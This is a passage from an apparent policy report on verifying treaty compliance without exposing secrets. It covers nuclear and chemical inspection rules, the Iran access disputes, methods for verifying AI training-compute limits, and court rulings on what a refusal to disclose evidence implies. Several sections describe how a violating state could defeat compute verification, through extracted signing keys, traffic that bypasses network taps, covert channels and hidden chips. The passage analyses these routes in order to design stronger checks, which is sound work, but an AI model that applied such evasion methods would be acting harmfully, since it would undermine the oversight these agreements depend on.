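The article also sets a stricter test than the chemical convention does. The arrangements may not stop the agency from doing the work it needs to do to provide "credible assurance" that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. This test depends on the outcome of the inspection, so a sincere effort by the host isn't enough if it fails. A state may also tell the agency in advance where it might want managed access. The agency could then judge a claim of secrecy partly by whether the state made the claim before any accusation.

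Under the protocol, the agency must also normally give the state 24 hours' notice of access, with written reasons. If it finds a question or inconsistency, it must give the state a chance to explain, usually before requesting access, and may not draw a conclusion until the state has had that chance.

The protocol's main weakness is that it sets no deadline for settling disputes over access or other means. In January 2020 the IAEA asked to take samples at two undeclared places in Iran, and Iran kept inspectors out until after the two sides reached an agreement that August. The samples contained uranium particles that had been through industrial processing. In this case the refusals were a sign that there was something to find, but they also gave Iran about seven months to clean up.

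If a state keeps refusing and the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone to weapons, the basic safeguards agreement lets the agency's Board of Governors report the state to the UN Security Council. The Board doesn't have to conclude that the state has diverted any material.

### The 24-day limit in the Iran deal

The 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action limited Iran's nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. President Obama said that inspectors would have access "where necessary, when necessary". Chin and Lincy (2015), in *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?*, wrote that in practice this meant access within 24 days if five parties agreed, under an arrangement lasting 15 years.

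Section Q of the Iran nuclear deal's first annex set out how the IAEA could seek access to places that Iran had not declared. The IAEA would first explain its concern and ask for clarification, a stage with no time limit. If the answer was unsatisfactory, it could request access in writing. Iran could then propose another way of showing that the place had no undeclared nuclear material or activities, and the IAEA was to consider the proposal promptly. They had 14 days from the request to agree on access or a workable alternative. If they failed, the dispute went to a Joint Commission of the deal's participants for up to seven days, and Iran then had three days to comply.

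INSS's *JCPOA Provisions for Access to Suspect Sites* points out that only the IAEA could start this process. A government with suspicions had to persuade the agency to act, whereas any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection. Limiting requests to the IAEA reduced the risk that they would be made for espionage or harassment, but it also made the procedure depend on the agency's willingness to confront Iran.

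The eight members of the JCPOA's Joint Commission were Iran, China, Russia, France, Germany, Britain, the United States and the European Union's foreign policy chief. *JCPOA Annex IV* normally required consensus, but five votes were enough in an access dispute, so the five Western members could outvote Iran, China and Russia. After the United States left the deal in 2018, the four remaining Western members needed a fifth vote from China, Russia or Iran. A rule for judging an inspected state's answers can stop working when one government leaves, even if the text doesn't change.

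Analysts described the commission's power differently. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the deal's wording has the commission "advise" on the necessary means. *Verification Under the Iran Deal*, by NIAC, an Iranian American advocacy group that supported the deal, called the commission's decision binding and treated noncompliance as a violation in itself. The deal's text supports NIAC on the main point, since it provides that Iran "would implement the necessary means" within three days.

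Under the deal's dispute procedure, a participant could take a complaint through several weeks of talks and then to the Security Council. The earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. A single Western power could thus restore UN sanctions over a refusal without persuading anyone that Iran was building a weapon.

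That happened to the deal as a whole in 2025. According to The New Arab's *Iran refuses to allow IAEA access to nuclear facilities* (2026), Western powers say they completed the process in late September, while Iran calls it void. Iran, backed by Russia and China, also argues that the Security Council resolution behind the deal expired on October 18, 2025. On either account, the Section Q procedure is no longer operating. The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) also includes a clause stating that its provisions set no precedent for any other state, so its drafters never intended the procedure as a general model.

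### Who chooses and who decides

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Additional Protocol | Section Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the option | Host and inspectors negotiate | State asks for shielding or offers other means; IAEA must agree the arrangements | Iran proposes; IAEA must agree |
| Who judges whether it is enough | Inspectors report; Executive Council decides | IAEA, then its Board | IAEA, then the Joint Commission |
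| Deadline | Access within 108 hours of arrival | Usually 24 hours' notice; no limit on disputes | 24 days from the request for access |
| What can follow a refusal | Loss of treaty rights, collective measures or referral to the UN | Finding of non-compliance and report to the Security Council | Breach of the deal and return of sanctions |

In all three, the inspected state has a large say in which option is used, but somebody else decides whether its answer is good enough. A refusal can have consequences without proof of the underlying violation. None of the texts contains a presumption that a state which declines every option has cheated, although courts have developed rules about what they may infer from missing evidence. The political bodies that read the reports are still free to conclude that such a state has cheated.

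These provisions also differ from a strict menu because phrases such as "other means" and "other methods" leave the list of options open. An open list helps a compliant state with an unusual problem, since the state can propose a solution the drafters never considered. But it also makes a refusal hard to identify, because a state that has rejected five proposals can always offer a sixth and so has not yet declined every option.

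Section Q of the Iran nuclear deal dealt best with the problem of repeated counterproposals. Iran could suggest any alternative to access, but after 14 days the choice could pass to the Joint Commission. After that, Iran could not have satisfied the request by making another proposal. The Chemical Weapons Convention's 108-hour limit is much shorter but settles less, because it guarantees entry to the site and leaves access to each room to negotiation.

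### What little practice there has been

The chemical convention's rules for challenge inspections are the most detailed of the three, but there is no public record of any government requesting one. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one after the April 2018 chemical attack in Douma, Syria, instead of launching airstrikes a week later.

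Governments may hold back from requesting inspections because of the rules. A request must include all appropriate information behind the suspicion, which may expose intelligence sources, and the accused state then has days to prepare. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser has helped to clear a state that it may still believe is guilty. An accuser that doubts an inspection would detect a violation can therefore be as reluctant to request one as a violator would be.

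Lack of money may be another obstacle. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because of unpaid American contributions, and might have to pause work on destroying banned munitions in Syria. The annex allows a state to ask, before it files a request, whether the inspectorate can act immediately. If the inspectorate can't afford to staff an option, a compliant state can't use that option to clear itself.

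While governments were negotiating the convention, British officials staged several practice inspections at their own military sites and concluded that a well-prepared host could usually protect its secrets and still answer the concern. This supports the idea that compliant states can tolerate managed access. It shows much less about whether violators would fail to answer the concern, because the hosts had no weapons program to hide and no reason to obstruct the team. The exercises also do not show how a government would behave if it thought the inspectors were working for its enemies.

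Parchin, a military complex southeast of Tehran, was a practical test of a less revealing option. The IAEA suspected that Iran had tested explosives for a nuclear weapon there and had been asking to visit a particular building since early 2012. In July 2015, alongside the main deal, the agency and Iran signed a "road map" for settling such questions. Chin and Lincy reported that the road map left access to Parchin to a "separate arrangement". That arrangement was made outside Section Q, which had not yet taken effect.

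That September, Iranian technicians themselves wiped the building's surfaces for samples, and Iran said no IAEA inspectors were present. Critics objected that the agency had let a suspect collect the evidence. The agency replied that it had monitored the work and could vouch for the samples.

The condition of the building may have mattered more than who took the samples. Satellite images showed that Iran had carried out extensive work at the site after the agency first asked to see it. In its final assessment, in December 2015, the agency found that this work had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there. The samples contained two particles of what appeared to be processed natural uranium, too few to establish that nuclear material had been used. A building that never held uranium and one that Iran had thoroughly cleaned could both produce this result, so it was weak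 evidence either way, and inspectors taking their own samples would have faced much the same problem.

The agency still found that the samples and satellite images did not support Iran's account of the building as a chemical store. Across all the allegations, it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear weapon until the end of 2003, with some activities afterward. A weak option did not prevent an unfavorable finding when the agency had other evidence.

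The finding had little effect on what Iran received. According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix C*, Iran had to supply the information the IAEA required before it could get sanctions relief, but the relief did not depend on what that information showed. The **Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action** also committed the six powers negotiating with Iran to submit a resolution to the IAEA's Board "with a view to closing the issue", months before they could know the results. The Board closed it in December. In the terms of the screening model, the penalty for failing the check was close to zero, so even a violator had good reason to accept, and Iran's agreement to the sampling was no evidence of innocence. The six powers may have judged that limits on Iran's future program mattered more than a full account of its past.

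Iran's refusal has lasted longer. It suspended cooperation with the IAEA after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran later admitted inspectors to undamaged sites such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not to the bombed ones, and supplied no updated reports on its nuclear material. The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2026, and on September 9 it voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report the country to the Security Council. Russia and China, which can veto any action there, voted against.

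Iran has given two reasons for refusing access. Its ambassador said the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible". In November, Iran added that nothing guaranteed that the United States, as a member of the IAEA's Board, would not use inspection data for further attacks. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* reports the Western reply that the agency's director general sees no technical obstacle to a visit. That answers the ambassador's point about safety but does not reduce the fear of attack, particularly as the two countries have been at war since February 2026.

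An interim agreement in June did not resolve the matter. The agency's director general said the agreement required access for inspectors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*, while Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal.

The refusal shows that Iran breached its safeguards duties, but it is much weaker evidence that Iran has moved uranium into a weapons program. Its stock of highly enriched uranium, some close to weapons grade, is unaccounted for. A government that had diverted this material would hide it, but so might one that had stored it somewhere safe from bombing. Managed access is poorly suited to this problem, because covering unrelated equipment doesn't help when inspectors need to know the uranium's location and an attacker would want to know it too. A less revealing option would have to confirm how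 much uranium Iran holds without disclosing where it is.

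## Attestation, recomputation and zero-knowledge proofs for AI compute

A dispute over an AI data center resembles the one over Iran's uranium because the records that would settle it are the ones the government most wants to keep from a rival. Attestation, recomputation and zero-knowledge proofs are ways to check those records without handing them over. All three can fairly be judged by whether they can establish that a particular cluster (a linked group of AI chips) ran no training above the agreed limit.

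### What the claim requires

To confirm a negative claim like this one, the verifier has to account for most of what the chips could have done. Suppose the data center in the opening example has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In ten weeks they could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations. If the limit is 10²⁵, a threshold the EU's AI Act already uses, a run at the limit would use only about 4% of that capacity, so the verifier would need an explanation for the other 96%. At a site with 10,000 chips, the same run would use 41%, so an explanation for about 60% would be enough. A violator could also spread a run over several sites, so the verifier has to add up the unexplained capacity at all of them.

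A state can support the claim by showing that nearly all the capacity went to inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. Or it can admit to some training and show that each run stayed below the limit. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes the second approach as arguably harder, although it allows some training to continue. The state in the example says its site serves commercial customers, so proof of inference would be enough.

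### Attestation: signed reports from the chip

A chip that supports attestation contains a secret signing key. At startup, it computes a hash of its software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The verifier sends a random number so the operator (the company or agency running the data center) can't reuse an old answer. The chip then signs a statement containing the random number, the hash and whatever facts the agreement requires, and the verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key.

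For a training limit, those facts would have to include how many operations each chip performed and which chips worked together. Otherwise, 100,000 chips could each report a modest total while together exceeding the limit. The verifier would learn nothing about the model or the data, but it would learn the totals, which might be sensitive, and perhaps the software's fingerprint.

Modern processors and some AI chips already on sale can show that nobody has tampered with their code and that the expected model is loaded, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a technical meeting published by the research organization FAR.AI. But current versions are typically impractical for large-scale training, or for the most powerful models, which need several terabytes of memory.

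Attestation requires the verifier to trust the chip's designer, its manufacturer and whoever manages the keys. A violator that extracts a key can sign any statement it likes. *AViD Workshop 2026* warns that attestation products typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and a violator that owns the data center can take as long as it needs to carry one out. The workshop account concludes that attestation from inside a hostile state's data center is unlikely to be enough on its own.

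Checking more chips does little to catch a violator that can defeat attestation. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper, points out that attackers can practice in secret on copies of the equipment. An attack that works on one chip will probably work on thousands of identical ones. If there is a 20% chance that a violator has such an attack, it will pass about 20% of the time, whether the verifier checks ten chips or 10,000. The 20% is only illustrative, since nobody has published a pass rate for attestation against a determined state.

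Rivals have the same reasons to distrust each other's chips as they have to distrust any other sealed device. China may fear that American-designed chips contain a hidden way to leak secrets or obey outside commands, and inspection can't easily show whether they do. Cankaya describes an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon during manufacture. They added no components and left the layout unchanged, so the alteration was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

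Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rivals can both trust. Cankaya says they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips, and he recommends that the field put little effort into building AI chips that rivals can both trust. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang estimate in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026) that custom chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about the long run. They think features built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method, but that states might have to replace insecure chips first.

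### Recomputation: rerunning a random sample

Recomputation tries to avoid the need for a chip that both sides trust. In Cankaya's design, it works as follows:

1. Network taps, which copy traffic as it passes, sit on the links into and out of a group of AI chips. They turn the traffic into hashes and sign them.
2. The hashes travel over a fiber that splits, so that both sides receive them. The operator recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to make sure that the taps sent nothing else.
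3. The operator keeps the original traffic, or the means to reproduce it, and a list of the work it belonged to.
4. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the operator feeds the matching data into a sealed facility inside its own data center.
5. Separate machines trusted by the operator, the verifier and a third party each rerun the recorded work, compare the output with the record, and check whether the work was permitted.
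6. A result leaves the facility only if the machines agree. If there is no problem, it may contain nothing but the hashes that the verifier asked about.

An operator that can't produce data matching a hash fails the check outright. A rerun with a different output or a disagreement between the machines leads to an investigation.

The reruns need fast AI chips, which neither side can fully trust. Cankaya proposes having a much simpler device supervise each fast chip. The device gives the chip the inputs but withholds the output that the operator recorded, so a compromised chip can't copy it. The device then compares the chip's output with the recorded one.

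Ben Harack and colleagues also considered a mutually verified data center in their 2025 report *Verification for International AI Governance*. A small facility that both sides can guard closely is easier to secure than all the buildings it checks. Cankaya would put one inside each monitored data center, so that secrets never leave, even in encrypted form. A single shared facility would mean fewer places to guard, but secrets would have to leave the monitored data centers.

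#### How many records to rerun

Suppose that 1% of a very large set of records is false. The chance that one randomly chosen record is genuine is 99%, so the chance that n of them are all genuine is 0.99ⁿ. If a rerun always exposes a false record, then

probability of catching at least one = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

With 100 records, the verifier has a 63% chance of catching at least one, and with 300 it has a 95% chance. These figures don't depend on the total number of records, so sampling is attractive for a huge data center. In the 100,000-chip example, a hidden run at the limit would make up about 4% of the work, so a sample of 100 records would expose it about 98% of the time. This assumes each record covers the same amount of computation. If some cover more, the verifier should pick them with proportionally higher probability, or a violator could put its entire run into a few very large records.

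A larger sample also produces more false alarms. A rerun may fail because of a software fault or a bit that flipped in memory. If this happens to one honest record in 10,000, a rule that fails the state after any mismatch gives these results:

| Records rerun | Violator's pass rate (q), if 1% of records are false | False alarm rate (α) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 1% |
| 300 | 5% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 9.5% |

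The verifier can do better by rerunning 1,000 records and failing the state only after two or more mismatches. The pass rate is then 0.05% and the false alarm rate 0.5%, low enough that a wide range of penalties for refusal satisfy the sorting condition. These rates assume that mismatches are independent, but a faulty software update could produce hundreds at once, so the parties still need a way to investigate before anyone declares a violation. Cankaya calls for testing to identify typical false positives, and for an agreed series of steps that ends by attributing a mismatch to error or malice.

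Honest reruns must also give identical answers, which is difficult because AI chips round numbers after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. Cankaya argues that an operator can solve this by recording the chip model, the exact weights, how it divided the work among chips, the software versions, and how many requests it processed together. Only the number of requests processed together changes from moment to moment during inference. He has built an emulator that reproduces this rounding exactly for a small, 4-billion-parameter model, but has not yet optimized it for speed.

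Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that making results repeatable slows training by 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight chips. The slowdown would be much larger for some ways of dividing larger models among chips, unless engineers write new software for them.

#### Getting around the taps

A violator would probably leave a forbidden run out of its records rather than falsify 4% of them. The taps are meant to prevent this, because the operator must be able to explain all the traffic they record. But the taps don't record work that stays inside the monitored group.

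Cankaya suggests groups of a few hundred chips for inference. At the speed assumed earlier, 500 chips would need about 19 months to perform 10²⁵ operations. To finish in ten weeks, a violator would have to combine many groups, which would exchange large amounts of data through the taps. Inference sites are much easier to check than sites that openly train large models, because the latter need bigger groups or taps on the much faster links between chips.

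A violator might try to send data past the taps by radio, through the power lines or as sound. Cankaya thinks it is much easier for defenders to hold such hidden channels below a few kilobits a second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, smuggling out a two-terabyte model would take about 500 years. Someone could carry it out on a drive much faster, so his design also requires continuous monitoring of who enters the building and what they touch.

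Further checks can limit what the chips do between recorded jobs. The verifier can have the operator fill all free memory with random data and then ask for pieces of it, leaving no room for a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of chips and hours for its solid-state drives. Power sensors can show whether chips that the operator lists as idle are busy. Their readings are coarse, which limits what they reveal about the work, but they don't depend on the chips' own reports.

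The inspected state also faces some risk of leaks. The verifier's machine inside the sealed facility handles real secrets, and it could leak them by deliberately disagreeing with the other machines. Each deliberate fault of this kind reveals one bit. Stealing a large model this way would take trillions of faults, but 256 could reveal a typical encryption key. Cankaya proposes agreeing on a maximum number of faults, beyond which the verifier comes under suspicion.

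#### The first pilots

Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use network taps, but the complete system is much less mature. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects that combine parts of it. In one, Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a recomputation pilot with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot uses DiFR, a statistical method for checking whether a model produced a given output even when a rerun doesn't match exactly.

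Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed on racks of Nvidia H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, which tries to defeat the checks, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This should produce more credible evidence than a developer's own tests. However, Amodo's description contains no pass rates or false alarm rates for either project, and testing one rack is very different from checking 100,000 chips in a hostile country. The percentages in the sampling table therefore show what perfect reruns could achieve, not pilot results.

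Cankaya hopes the added equipment will cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. One of the missing parts is a hardwired device that removes hidden signals from network traffic. The most advanced version he knows of is a reprogrammed commercial switch, which might not withstand sabotage by a state.

### Zero-knowledge proofs: the warhead precedent

The sealed facility would be unnecessary if the operator could prove the result mathematically. Researchers first adapted that idea to arms control for nuclear warheads, where an inspector needs to confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real warhead without learning how to build one.

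In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to verify a warhead without revealing its design. The host sends neutrons through the object toward a set of detectors. The resulting pattern would normally reveal the design, so the host secretly loads each detector beforehand with enough counts that a real warhead would bring them all to the same total. If a real warhead would add 3,200 counts at one detector, for example, the host loads 1,800 to make 5,000. The inspector then sees a blank image, apart from random noise. If someone has removed material from the object, more neutrons get through and some totals are too high.

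A dishonest host could load the detectors to suit a fake. To guard against this, the host prepares two supposedly identical sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses at random which to use on the object and which on a reference warhead. A set prepared for the fake has a one in two chance of being used on the reference warhead, where it gives the wrong totals. After ten independent rounds, a cheating host has less than a one in 1,000 chance of escaping detection.

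Glaser and colleagues tested the method in computer simulations, and a 2016 experiment used metal cubes in place of warheads. The method shows only that an object matches the reference warhead. The inspector needs another reason to believe that the reference is real, such as having picked it from a deployed missile. Similarly, a proof about AI can show that a set of records matches a permitted computation, but the verifier needs the taps, or something like them, to know that the records describe what the chips did.

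#### Proving inference

A computation inside an AI model consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and checking a product takes far less work than computing it. Multiplying two tables with 1,000 rows and columns by the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. To check the claimed answer, one can multiply both sides of the equation by a random column of numbers and see whether the results agree, which takes about three million. A wrong answer will almost certainly fail this check.

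Modern proof systems extend this kind of shortcut to entire programs. The operator first commits to the model's weights by publishing a fingerprint of them, then proves that a model with those weights produced a given reply. The operator can use random masking to hide everything else. The main drawback is the extra work of preparing the proof.

The computation needed for these proofs has fallen quickly. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one chip to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens (units of text, often parts of words). Two systems from November 2026 handle larger models. One is FlashProve, from Anthropic and academic and industry partners. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports its performance. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes the other system.

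| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active for each token | 32 billion parameters |
| Cost of a proof, relative to running the model | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | 106 to 477 MiB |
| Time to check a proof | About 17 seconds | 19 to 56 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The relative computing overheads aren't directly comparable because the developers measured them against different software and hardware. Whether a system hides a model's weights matters more for a menu of disclosure options. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal a model's weights, so Sable currently suits only models whose weights are already public.

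Even a 94-fold overhead is practical for a sample. At FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens a second on one H100, proving 300 requests of 1,024 tokens each would take about 47 minutes. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the chance that a false proof passes is less than one in 10³⁰ for Sable. Software mistakes are a more realistic danger. FlashProve uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to establish that its protocol is sound, but Pogorelec notes that it doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

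A larger obstacle is that both systems prove a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, while ordinary models use rounded decimals. According to Solberg, FlashProve's first-choice token differs from the ordinary model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another, and Sable's differs at about 14%. An operator would therefore have to always serve customers the whole-number version, or its everyday records wouldn't match the proofs. When serving 32 requests at once, Sable's version generates text at 79% of the speed of a common low-precision alternative.

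Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify "AI pacing requirements", rules that slow the development of AI. The proofs would support the test claim only indirectly, because each one shows that a known model produced one reply. To rule out a large training run, the verifier must also know that replies of this kind account for at least 96% of what the 100,000 chips could have done. Proofs can therefore replace the sealed facility, but not the taps and the checks on idle capacity. Cankaya treats them as a second plan, to adopt if they mature.

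#### Proving training

Proving the training itself would address the limit directly, but it has looked far too expensive. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report an estimate by Baker and colleagues that the proof would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training. At that rate, proving a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion. The proof would also expose the model's architecture (how its parts are arranged), which companies guard closely.

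The estimate still holds for the usual approach of proving every training step. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) confirm in *zkLLMPoT* that proving the full training of a large language model still takes too much computation to be practical. An earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a fairly small image-recognition model, and a large language model may take hundreds of thousands of steps.

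Liang and colleagues avoid that burden by proving how well the finished model performs. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves the model's score without revealing the weights. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. The proving time doesn't depend on how long the training lasted, which is convenient for an auditor but makes the method unsuitable for enforcing a limit on training. A violator could also submit a weak model and hide a stronger one. The method is much better suited to rules about what a declared model may do.

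Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only a sample of training steps. The developer commits in advance to the architecture, training data and starting weights. During the run, it publishes hashes of intermediate results while taps record traffic between servers. The auditor then picks steps at random. The developer reruns each one on its own chips and supplies the results to a proof program. The program checks them against the hashes and tests randomly chosen operations without revealing the architecture.

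A chain of such proofs could enforce a compute limit by counting training steps. A common approximation is that each step takes six operations per parameter per token. A step that trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 16 million tokens therefore takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, and the run would reach a limit of 10²⁵ after roughly 260,000 steps. The proof would also have to show that training started from scratch, because starting from an already trained model would hide the earlier computation.

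The designers estimate that their system would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run, mostly to make the results repeatable. This estimate leaves out the cost of producing the proofs, so it can't be compared directly with the 500,000-fold figure. Nobody has built the system yet, and its designers list 13 open problems. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, which would mean mid-2029.

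The first version would also cover only models that use all their parameters for every token and are trained in a single data center. Many leading models, including the one in the FlashProve test, use a different part of the network for each token. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. A developer could end the provable part of a run early and finish training with methods the proof doesn't cover.

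### Chips that nobody declared

All these methods check only chips the verifier knows about. Even a perfect proof covering a million declared chips would show nothing about 20,000 hidden ones, which at the speed assumed earlier could perform 10²⁵ operations in about two weeks.

A violator that trains secretly at another site can accept any check of its declared cluster and pass honestly. If 40% of violators do this, even a perfect check of the declared sites clears that 40%. These violators have no reason to refuse the check, so refusals don't help to identify them. A pass should therefore settle only the concern about the cluster that was checked. In the opening example, suspicion arose from one building's power use, so an answer about that building would still be useful.

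Baker and colleagues separate the search for hidden data centers from checks on declared ones. They suggest three methods that rely on people: whistleblower protection programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence. These require little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. A large hidden site also needs chips, power and construction work, any of which may attract attention.

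On-site inspectors can help find unlisted chips inside a declared building, which is a smaller version of the problem. They can count racks, trace cables and compare serial numbers with the declaration. They are less useful for reconstructing a run that ended weeks ago, because the operator may have deleted the records.

The more private options depend entirely on such records, so they work only if the taps or attestation features were in place before the dispute. Someone must also inspect and guard that equipment. A state that wants to keep foreign inspectors out during a crisis would have to let them in earlier, when they would have less reason to search for anything in particular.

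None of the technical options is ready for a treaty between rivals. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, surveys the field in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* and judges that a pause on training agreed today would probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on means such as inspectors and satellites. Baker and colleagues similarly expected in 2025 that states could get around the technical methods until research made substantial progress. Work in 2026 has produced much better prototypes, especially for inference, but no published test against an opponent with a state's resources.

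| Option | What it exposes | How a violator could pass | Cost | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | Potentially everything at the site, including files that are easy to copy | Delete or move records before inspectors arrive | Low in money, high in secrecy | Available |
| Managed access | Whatever the host leaves uncovered | Keep evidence among the shielded items | Low in money, moderate in secrecy | Available, but untested on AI data centers |
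| Attestation | Hardware, software fingerprint and totals; possible leaks through hidden chip functions | Extract a signing key or tamper with the chip | Low if chips have the feature, high if states must replace them | On sale for smaller workloads; unproven against a state |
| Recomputation | Results for sampled records, plus a few bits through deliberate faults | Bypass the taps or use capacity that the records leave unexplained | Target of under 10% of hardware cost | Small pilots |
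| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | Almost nothing beyond the result | Train on capacity that the proofs don't cover | About 72 to 94 times the cost of each request proved | Working prototype on a large model |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Almost nothing beyond the result, if the design works | Train outside the recorded run | Estimated 2% to 10% of training cost, plus the proofs | Design only |

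## How courts and tribunals treat refusal when confidential options exist

International courts offered confidential ways to answer an accusation long before anyone proposed sealed facilities for checking AI chips. A judge can read a secret document alone, or a state can black out the parts least relevant to the case. A state's refusal of such an offer can have three different legal effects.

A court may treat the refusal as evidence that makes the disputed fact more likely, and draw what lawyers call an adverse inference. It may also treat the refusal as a breach of the state's duty to answer, whether or not the accusation is true. Finally, it may shift the burden of producing evidence. The accuser normally has to prove its case, but after a shift the accused state loses unless it produces evidence that clears it.

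In the data center example, a tribunal that treated the refusal as evidence would weigh it alongside the power readings. One that treated it as a breach could penalize the state without deciding whether the forbidden run took place. One that shifted the burden of proof would find that the run took place unless the state showed otherwise. This would be hardest on a compliant state that had lost its records.

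### The orders Britain withheld

On October 22, 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The dispute went to the International Court of Justice, where Albania argued that the ships had violated its sovereignty because their voyage was a show of force. The Court asked Britain for the squadron's orders. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about the orders.

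The International Court of Justice (1949) decided that it could not draw any conclusion from the refusal that differed from those supported by the ships' actions. The ships had sailed in line, with their guns in the normal position, and had not opened fire even after two of them hit mines. The Court found, by 14 votes to two, that Britain had not violated Albania's sovereignty that day.

Decades later, *The Corfu Channel Case* (Carty, 2004) published the orders and the government's private debate about them. The Court had asked for the orders for its own use, so Albania did not have to see them. Officials also considered blacking out the sensitive passages, and enlarging the blanks so the cuts would look more substantial. The Admiralty, which ran the navy, conceded that its security objections were not strong enough to rule out showing the secret passages to the Court alone. Britain therefore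 declined a less revealing option that was available to it.

Britain's main reason for withholding the orders was fear of losing. The orders described the voyage as a test of Albania's reactions and provided for a bombardment of up to an hour if the Albanians fired. They also revealed that British aircraft had photographed Albanian defenses, which Britain had denied at the United Nations. The attorney general, Hartley Shawcross, thought that disclosure would probably cost Britain its damages. Some officials had a more innocent worry, that judges from the Soviet bloc would leak whatever they read. Prime Minister Clement Attlee decided in January 1949 to withhold the orders.

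Once Britain could show the orders to the Court alone, its refusal suggested that they contained something damaging. This supports the reasoning behind offering a menu, but the refusal was much weaker evidence that Britain had broken the law. Shawcross believed the voyage was unlawful, while the Admiralty was sure it was lawful. The Court then ruled that a voyage meant to test Albania's attitude could be lawful if the ships behaved properly, and Carty concludes that the deception was probably unnecessary. A compliant state may refuse because it expects judges to misread its records, and keeping those records from its opponent does not address that concern.

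Britain also suffered no penalty for refusing. Shawcross had expected the refusal to arouse grave suspicion, and the Lord Chancellor, who headed the judiciary, had been certain that the Court would draw adverse inferences. The Admiralty correctly predicted that the Court would judge the ships by their actions. In the screening model, the penalty for refusal was close to zero, so even a state with a fairly good case had reason to refuse.

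### What the Court inferred about Albania

The same judgment shows how a court can use a state's silence. Britain argued that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. The International Court of Justice held that Albania's control of its waters did not prove this or shift the burden of proof. But because a state that controls the scene can keep its accuser from getting direct proof, the Court allowed the accuser "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact", provided those inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

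Several facts suggested that Albania knew about the mines. It had watched the channel so closely that it had fired on British ships that May. The nearest mine lay 500 meters from shore, and the Court's experts estimated that the minelayers had spent at least two hours in the area. After British ships found the mines, Albania protested about the ships but not about the minefield, and it opened no investigation. By 11 votes to five, the Court held Albania responsible for the explosions.

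Judge Zoričić disagreed. He wrote that Albania's new government had no experience of international practice, so its attitude was a poor guide to what it knew. In the terms used earlier, he thought c, the share of innocent states that would behave this way, was higher than the majority assumed.

The Court also held that a state in Albania's position may have to explain what happened, and cannot avoid this by saying that it knows nothing. This duty to produce information is milder than a shift in the burden of proof, because a state that fails to explain does not automatically lose.

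### A breach without an inference

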